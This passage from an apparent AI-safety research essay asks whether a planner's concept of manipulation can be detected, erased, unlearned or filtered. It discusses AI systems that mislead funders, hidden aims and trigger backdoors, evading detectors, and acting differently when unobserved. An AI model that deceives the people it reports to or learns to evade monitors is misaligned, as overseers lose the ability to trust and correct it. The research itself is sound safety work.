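Here *own* is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral, and a negative *γ* means the component is a counterweight. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A backup component that switched on only after a failure should have produced a bend in the line. 52 of the 81 components tested were counterweights.

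Gong and colleagues describe the backups in GPT-2 as dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit behaved like counterweights. Networks may contain both. The difference matters to a safety team because Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict a counterweight's strength from the model's weights, before removing anything. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation in an image model, so researchers should also expect it in world models that predict images.

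Interventions can also mislead by producing an effect that has little to do with the concept. An artificial change can activate a pathway that the network would not otherwise have used, or disturb unrelated features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts and how many other features changed. Both varied from feature to feature, and statistics collected beforehand could partly predict which features would steer cleanly. If strengthening a candidate makes the planner write misleading reports, the team should check what else changed before crediting the candidate.

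### Several explanations can fit one network

Even a network that researchers can examine completely may not have a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with only six hidden neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, which gave more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible.

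XOR is a simplified version of a test that a manipulation detector might need. If one input is 1 when the funder will believe that the new coating works, and the other is 1 when it does work, then XOR is 1 when the funder will be wrong. A network could compute this by checking separately for false hope and false doubt, then combining the results. Or it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The network has a part that represents false hope, where a monitor could be attached, only if the first explanation is right. If both explanations fit the same neurons, the usual tests can't settle whether that representation exists.

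The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when Méloux and colleagues trained it on several tasks at once, at least up to four. A large world model has far more neurons and tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues also point out that people may not always need a unique explanation. Two explanations that predict the same behaviour would work equally well for a monitor, but they could lead developers to delete different parts of the model.

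Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any translation between a network's activations and the steps of an algorithm, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched to almost any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and could still produce every possible output.

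The experiments used sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm first records which of the two names appears again, then answers with the other. The researchers trained a translation to pick out this record in a network's activations, copied the record from one sentence into another, and checked whether the network's new answer matched the algorithm's. With a flexible non-linear translation, the answers matched 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear translations came close to 100% only after the model had been trained.

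Sutter and colleagues caution that their proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a translation from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. But they scored their experiments on examples the translation had not seen, so the problem can arise in practice. A team that allows very flexible translations might wrongly conclude that a planner has a concept of manipulation. Allowing only linear translations will avoid that error but could miss a concept that the network stores non-linearly. The team can at least try the same translation on an untrained copy of the planner, and disregard any match that works equally well there.

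### Who decides that a model meant to manipulate

All five tests need examples where we know whether the model was trying to manipulate a person. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples even for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

The first difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, with no idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. To tell which of these a model resembles, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with the other party's beliefs.

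Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to assess loan applications on data biased against certain nationalities. Another system penalised the model for mentioning nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants from those countries in more critical language. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly. The solar cell planner's glowing reports could be a similar habit.

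A model that lies may also be role-playing. In one benchmark, a system prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent with a security breach to conceal, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but its answer read like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of its posture and voice. When researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts from this benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An author who writes dialogue for a liar isn't trying to fool the reader, so it is unclear whether "deceptive" is the right label.

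A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. If Gemini has accepted the claim, it is mistaken rather than lying when it says "I am Qwen".

Labels taken from a model's written reasoning are usually correct when the model writes that it intends to mislead someone. But when the model has that intention and doesn't write it down, this method labels it honest. A detector could therefore get a perfect score on such data and still miss all the unwritten cases, which are the ones it was built to find.

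Researchers can usually guess what an animal wants and then infer what it believes from what it does. With a chatbot, they often know neither what it wants nor what it believes. A planner with a separate value function is easier to interpret, because its designers can examine what it is trying to maximise and its actions may reveal its beliefs. If it tells a funder that a solar cell will reach 26% efficiency and then orders equipment suited to 24%, the order is good evidence that it didn't believe its own report.

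Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden aim, so they know the answer in advance. For example, they could train one copy of the planner to favour one supplier without admitting it, then give this copy and an ordinary one to a team that doesn't know which is which. If the team's candidate direction picks out the right copy, that is evidence that the direction represents the hidden aim.

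Testing the method on a deliberately trained case is only a partial remedy, because such a case may differ from a natural one. Models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger phrase are a common example, and Smith and colleagues suspect that many of them have learned a reflex instead of a strategy. Training a model on documents that treat a false claim as fact only sometimes makes it believe the claim, and is particularly likely to fail if the claim is implausible. An aim that a planner developed over long training might also be spread more widely through the network than one that researchers added in a short session. A team could reduce this doubt by hiding aims in several different ways and checking that its method finds them all, but it would still have to assume that a natural aim resembles at least one of them.

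### When almost every alarm is false

A detector that does well on a benchmark may be nearly useless in practice if manipulation is rare. As in the earlier example, suppose that one turn in 10,000 is manipulative and that a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest turns, which makes 9,999 false alarms in a million turns. If it also catches 95 of the 100 manipulative turns, the share of its alarms that are right is

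95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094,

or less than 1%. On a benchmark where half the examples are manipulative, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a team would need about 31,500 honest turns with no false alarms, and someone would have to be sure that all those turns were honest.

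Adding a second detector with the same error rates helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Both detectors would then flag about 90 manipulative turns and 100 honest ones, so 47% of the turns flagged by both would be manipulative. Two probes trained on the same examples are unlikely to be independent, because they will have learned the same confounds. Combining a probe with a check of the planner's predictions against its report might come closer to independence.

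The same arithmetic applies to the reviewers who supply the labels. If they mistakenly call 1% of honest turns manipulative, then in a million ordinary turns they will label about 10,000 as manipulative wrongly and at most 100 correctly. A probe trained on those labels would mostly learn the reviewers' mistakes. This is a strong reason to build examples deliberately, despite doubts about whether they resemble natural cases.

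### Finding a representation and showing that none exists

A team can support the claim that it found a representation of manipulation with one candidate that passes the tests. To support the claim that the planner has no such representation, or that the team has removed the only one, the team has to rule out every other place and form in which the planner could store one. That requires a complete account of the network, or at least of everything in it that can affect how the planner treats people.

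Current tools leave large gaps in any such account. The autoencoder that Tiwari and colleagues used failed to reproduce about a fifth of the signal in the activations they studied, and a search of its features would miss anything stored only in that fifth. Leaving a component out of an explanation is a claim about cause and effect, and Méloux and colleagues say that researchers should have to justify it. Removing each component by itself isn't enough to justify leaving it out, as the two-direction example shows.

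A planner may also manipulate people without storing anything that corresponds to manipulation. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can see the pattern and plan around it, but the program may have no feature for discovered attacks, because it finds each one through a new search of possible moves. The solar cell planner could arrive at misleading reports in the same way, so correctly finding that it has no manipulation feature would not be a reason to expect honest reports.

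Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in their XOR network because it had few neurons, but they consider this infeasible for large networks. For a large planner, developers can make a narrower claim about behaviour. If careful reviewers find no manipulation in 30,000 randomly chosen turns, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 under the conditions sampled. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise manipulation and that the planner doesn't behave differently when it can tell that someone is checking.

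## Whether removing or isolating the concept would prevent manipulation

A team with a candidate direction for manipulation in the solar cell planner can raise an alarm when the direction is active, lower the score of any plan that activates it, or delete the direction. The planner may also represent manipulation in ways the team hasn't found, so the team needs to know how badly each use would fail in that case.

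### Using an incomplete find

Suppose the planner would choose 100 misleading reports in a year. The direction is active for the 60 that exaggerate results, but not for the 40 that leave out bad results.

An alarm catches the 60 reports but misses the 40 omissions. It leaves the planner unchanged, so it misses only what the team failed to find. Investigators can also study the reports it catches, which might lead them to the omissions.

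A penalty can do worse because the planner may switch to whatever the detector misses, as in the earlier scoring example, and replace all 60 exaggerations with omissions. There would still be 100 misleading reports, but the direction would be inactive for all of them, so the developers might conclude that the penalty had worked. Using the penalty in training could also teach the model to evade the detector.

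Deletion might stop the exaggerations, but the omissions would continue. The developers would also lose their alarm, since a deleted direction is never active.

| Use | If the direction misses some manipulation | If it also responds to honest persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Some misleading reports get through | Reviewers spend time on honest reports |
| Penalty | The planner moves towards the kinds it misses | The planner avoids good arguments too |
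| Deletion | The missed kinds continue without an alarm | The planner gets worse at honest persuasion |

When researchers are unsure whether they have found the model's representation of manipulation, using it to raise an alarm is safest, provided that someone can stop the plan in time. Deleting the representation is more attractive when a planner sends thousands of messages a day and nobody can review them.

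### What linear erasure guarantees

The best-understood way to delete a concept from activations is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept exactly when every class has the same average activation. If misleading and honest plans have the same average, the best linear probe gives every plan the same score. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

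*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*x*]).

Here *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activation *x*. Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE to each layer in turn, which makes it harder for later layers to rebuild the concept. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the common practice of subtracting a concept's steering direction is a special case of LEACE for standardised activations. This practice therefore has the same limits.

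Suppose that 100 of 200 plans are misleading, and that each plan's activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the budget will rise and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the plan is misleading and 0 otherwise. The budget rises for 80 of the misleading plans and 20 of the honest ones, so the average activations are (0.8, 1) and (0.2, 0), which differ by (0.6, 1). A linear eraser can keep only a combination of the two numbers that has the same average for both groups, which is the budget number minus 0.6 times the misleading number.

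| Plan | Number of plans | Original activation | Reading after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, budget does not rise | 80 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Honest, budget rises | 20 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Misleading, budget does not rise | 20 | (0, 1) | −0.6 |
| Misleading, budget rises | 80 | (1, 1) | 0.4 |

Honest and misleading plans now both average 0.2, so the erasure has succeeded by LEACE's standard. But among the plans that raise the budget, the honest ones have a reading of 1 and the misleading ones 0.4, so anyone who knows what will happen to the budget can still tell honest plans from misleading ones. A non-linear classifier can separate them without that information, because all four readings are different. The planner's later layers are also non-linear, so they could recover the concept too.

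The guarantee also applies to a probe's average loss, not its accuracy. Flagging every reading below 0.5 classifies 60% of the plans correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The problem extends beyond this example. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when a concept and a task are associated, an eraser that ignores the task either destroys the linear signal for the task or leaves the concept linearly readable among cases with the same task label. In their chest X-ray example, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube. After erasure with LEACE, an attacker who had only the activations guessed chest tubes less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the erasure looked successful. But chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

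The alternative from He and colleagues removes the differences within each task class. In the solar cell example, this would remove the misleading number and leave the budget number intact. The planner could then predict budgets as well as before, and 80% of the plans that raise budgets would still be misleading. Both erasers give exact guarantees only for the data used to fit them, so they may work less well on new plans.

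Researchers have also tried to erase concepts so that non-linear readers cannot recover them. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier methods offer only limited guarantees. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove a concept gradually and measure how much useful information is lost. They lost less with representations from more capable models, which separate concepts better. That is encouraging for concepts that a model stores separately from the information it needs. But the difficulty in the solar cell example is that misleading reports bring in money, which a cleaner representation would not change.

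### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

LEACE edits activations but not the weights that produce the concept. Unlearning methods change the weights, usually by training the model further to perform badly on chosen material, but the model may still have the knowledge.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They split a set of facts into two groups, applied an unlearning method to both, then retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Because the retraining didn't include the tested facts, a model that could answer questions about them again must have kept the information. For facts from the model's main training, the unlearned model's accuracy was more than 88% of the original model's after the same retraining, with every method they tried.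 The facts came back even when the unlearning had been strong enough to damage the model's other abilities. Deeb and Roger concluded that most of the information was "hidden, not removed from the weights".

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning, so it can happen without a deliberate attack. This is a serious problem for a planner that keeps learning after release. Each funding round would give the solar cell planner new examples of how people respond to reports, which is close to the material its developers wanted to remove.

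The effects of newer unlearning methods last longer. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers made models unlearn a tenth of a dataset and then retrained them on a tenth of that material. With their best method, the retrained model stayed close to one that had never seen the material, measured by the length of the prompt needed to reproduce the missing text. This is good evidence that the method withstands a brief attempt to recover particular text, but the retraining used only 1% of the dataset, whereas a planner could encounter evidence about people every day.

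### Gradient routing

Normally, each training example produces a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. In gradient routing, designers multiply parts of the gradient by a mask as it travels back through the network. Where the mask is 0, that part of the network learns nothing from the example. The network still uses all its parts to make predictions, so the mask affects only what each part learns.

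Cloud and colleagues tried to isolate and remove knowledge of virology in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. When they deleted those units after training, the model's loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion damaged the model's performance well beyond virology.

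They repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of biology with 20 steps on two examples. Afterwards, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. On average, the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than it originally had on the biology texts, and 3% less on ordinary text. The deletion therefore affected biology more, but the model may still know a great deal of virology.

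Gradient routing is most useful when labels are incomplete. In a smaller experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of forests from a model trained on children's stories. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than training without the labelled stories did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories. They attribute the stronger removal to absorption, the effect seen earlier with "California". An alternative design, in which the region took no part in processing unlabelled stories, did not have this effect.

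The researchers' closest experiment to a planner used an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with two kinds of goal square, Diamond and Ghost. They wanted the agent to go to Diamond, but in only some episodes could they see which square it had reached, and the agent could tell in advance which squares they would be able to check. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided Ghost when they could check and went to a nearby Ghost when they couldn't. With gradient routing, they used the episodes they could check to train one module to reach Diamond and another to reach Ghost, then ran the agent with only the Diamond module. When they could check 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight.

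This result is promising because a planner that exaggerates only when auditors aren't looking would pose a similar problem. But Cloud and colleagues warn that the method works only if the remaining module still behaves coherently. Walking to Diamond doesn't require knowing how to reach Ghost, whereas writing an honest report takes most of the same skills as writing a misleading one. Deleting the module for misleading reports might therefore leave a planner that can't write a useful report.

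Designers could also keep the module and monitor it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in a localised module could reveal when a model is using the module's ability, and developers could then restrict who has access to it. Monitoring would give the solar cell team an alarm without a search, but it would miss any manipulation that the planner had learned outside the module.

### Selective gradient masking

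In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The earlier method blocks gradients at certain activations, which still lets some of the chosen text change weights outside the region. Selective gradient masking calculates the gradients normally, then sets them to zero for every weight outside the region.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to isolate biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. Articles labelled as biology could update only these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so that the network learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles normally. After training, they set the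 reserved weights to zero.

At the same level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained without the biology articles. It was also worse at this than a model trained with a stricter filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, yet it kept some of the useful knowledge from those subjects. The method needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

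The biology knowledge also returned slowly. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost that knowledge.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Stricter filter | 350 | 92 million |
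| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Leaving material out, or isolating it from the start, therefore lasts much longer than making a model unlearn it later. But all these models eventually recovered, so a planner with enough experience of people could recover the concept too.

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to isolate Spanish in one region of each model. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of these two numbers, 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. In the largest model used for this test, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Within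 the range tested, from 8 million to 64 million parameters, leakage was lower in larger models.

These rates are low, but there is far more text about people than about biology. Suppose a large model learns from a trillion tokens that reveal something about people, and its designers fail to label 40% of them. With 1% leakage, the rest of the model would learn as much about people from those 400 billion unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model learns from 4 billion, slightly more than the Wikipedia dataset in the biology experiment. A very large model might leak less, but nobody has measured leakage for a subject this broad.

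The method also needs training text without the concept, so that the network can learn to work without the reserved region. Such text is easy to find when the concept is Spanish, because plenty of stories contain no Spanish. If the concept is people, the designers might have little to use besides mathematical proofs and chemical databases. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their models were too small for direct tests of dangerous abilities, so the researchers measured prediction loss, which may not reflect what a model can do.

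### Leaving the material out of training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for filtering. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage by excluding every document that contained at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and were no worse at anything else the researchers tested.

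The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. Most safeguards added after training fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A filter on knowledge of people would have the same weakness, because the solar cell planner has to read the funder's emails, guidelines and past decisions to do its job.

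Filtering can also fail when an ability depends on more general skills. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%. The released version therefore improved on Kimi K3 by 47.7 points without the material, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point improvement with it.

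One explanation is that hacking is mostly programming, and the new model is a much better programmer. Another is that K3 had already learned about attacks. According to Kimi's technical blog, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, so removing material from the later training would not erase what K3 already knew. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right. Either would be a problem for a filter on manipulation, since a planner that gets better at writing, negotiating and explaining will probably get better at influencing people.

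A filter for knowledge of people would also have to remove far more than 8% of the documents. Weapons-related biology has its own vocabulary, while people appear in novels, news, product reviews, legal judgments and code comments. Even physics papers include thanks to funders and responses to objections that reviewers might raise. A word-based filter would have to look for words like "she", "believed" and "sorry", and would reject most of what people have written. Developers could train a narrow model only on measurements of materials, and it would learn very little about people. But filtering doesn't seem able to produce a general language model without knowledge of people, because predicting text means predicting what people write.

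Filtering out only the text about manipulation is more realistic, because manuals on high-pressure selling and collections of fraudulent emails are easier to identify. But the model would still learn from the remaining text what people hope for, fear and overlook, and it could use that to work out much of how to manipulate them.

### Reaching the funder by another route

Suppose the developers succeed, and the solar cell planner has no concept of manipulation, belief or even people. It still has records of past reports and the budgets that followed. From these it learns that the budget rises by €10,000 for each percentage point of forecast efficiency above 24%, and falls by €20,000 for each setback reported. The laboratory really expects 24% and has had three setbacks.

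| Report | Forecast | Setbacks mentioned | Predicted change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 24% | 3 | −€60,000 |
| Leaves out the setbacks | 24% | 0 | €0 |
| Leaves them out and exaggerates | 26% | 0 | +€20,000 |

A bigger budget leads to a better cell, so the planner chooses the last report. It does what a manipulator would do, using a rule about which messages lead to more funding. An engineer who searched the planner would find two numbers that describe a document and one that describes an account balance. Mayer's proposed algorithm, which keeps only the concepts a task requires, would keep all three because they help predict how many experiments the laboratory can afford.

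The developers could delete the link between reports and budgets, but honest applications also depend on it. Without it, the planner would have no reason to send a report, or to prefer a clear report to a blank one.

However, the missing concepts would limit what the planner could do. If every past report had been honest, high forecasts would always have gone with good results, so the planner couldn't tell from the records alone which had brought in the money. A planner that understood people would know that the funder sees only the report, but this one might attribute the money to the results and so have no reason to exaggerate. It would also fail to foresee that the funder might visit the laboratory and check, unless this had happened before. And what it had learned about one funder might be useless with another.

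Deleting the concept should therefore work best against influence that is new, tailored to one person and carefully hidden. It would be much less effective where the planner can try many messages and see the results. Advertisers do this when they test two versions of a page and keep whichever sells more, and they don't need a theory of why it works. A planner that sends 10,000 funding requests could learn the same way.

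A network can also form concepts that its designers didn't choose. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes a language model built to be readable, with about 33,000 concepts labelled in advance. The model learned about 100,000 more without labels, including one for the word "you" in six languages, and it stores whatever is left over in a separate component. If designers blocked a labelled concept of manipulation, the model could learn a similar one among its unlabelled concepts or in the leftover component. Guide Labs did not test whether this happens.

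The experiments on erasure, unlearning and filtering also haven't directly tested the route through budgets. They mostly measured whether a model could still supply information, not whether a planner found another way to the same result. A team could test this in simulation by deleting the planner's representation of people, having the planner apply to simulated funders, and counting how often its reports left the funders with false beliefs. If the count fell and stayed low over thousands of applications, Byrnes's argument that planning leads back to people would be weaker than it now looks.

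### The cost of ignorance

A planner has to understand manipulation to avoid it deliberately. Suppose the laboratory has made 40 cells with an average efficiency of 23%, and the best one reached 26%. The sentence "Our new cell has reached 26%" is true, but the funder will take 26% as typical. A planner that can predict what the funder will conclude could notice this and add the average. A planner without that ability can't tell that the sentence is misleading, and will include it if doing so tends to bring in more money.

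Telling the planner not to manipulate anyone wouldn't solve this, because the planner can't represent manipulation. The developers would have to list forbidden acts instead, such as leaving out a failed test, and the list would have gaps.

The planner would also be easier to manipulate. A supplier might invent a deadline to hurry it into a bad contract, or a rival laboratory might send it reports that falsely praise a useless material. Someone who knows that people sometimes lie to get money would be suspicious. The planner could rely only on its records of which suppliers had delivered in the past, and it would have none for a new supplier.

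Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that when two abilities depend on each other, removing one may necessarily harm the other. They claim only that gradient routing might reduce this trade-off. Honest persuasion and manipulation both depend on predicting what someone will believe, so they are probably harder to separate than virology and the rest of biology.

Developers might reduce this drawback by using two models. Shilov and colleagues point out that one training run produces both a complete model and, once they delete the reserved region, a restricted one. The restricted model could plan the solar cell research while the complete model checked its reports. The complete model could predict how a funder would read "26%" and compare that reading with the laboratory's measurements. It would need its own safeguards, but it wouldn't be choosing plans to improve the cell, so it would have less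 reason to mislead anyone.

The developers would have to limit the checker's feedback to the planner. If the feedback explained that a report was misleading because funders assume the best result is typical, it would supply the knowledge that the developers had removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that models can use such knowledge once it is in the prompt. A yes or no would reveal less, but a planner that submitted thousands of reports could still learn from the answers which wordings pass.
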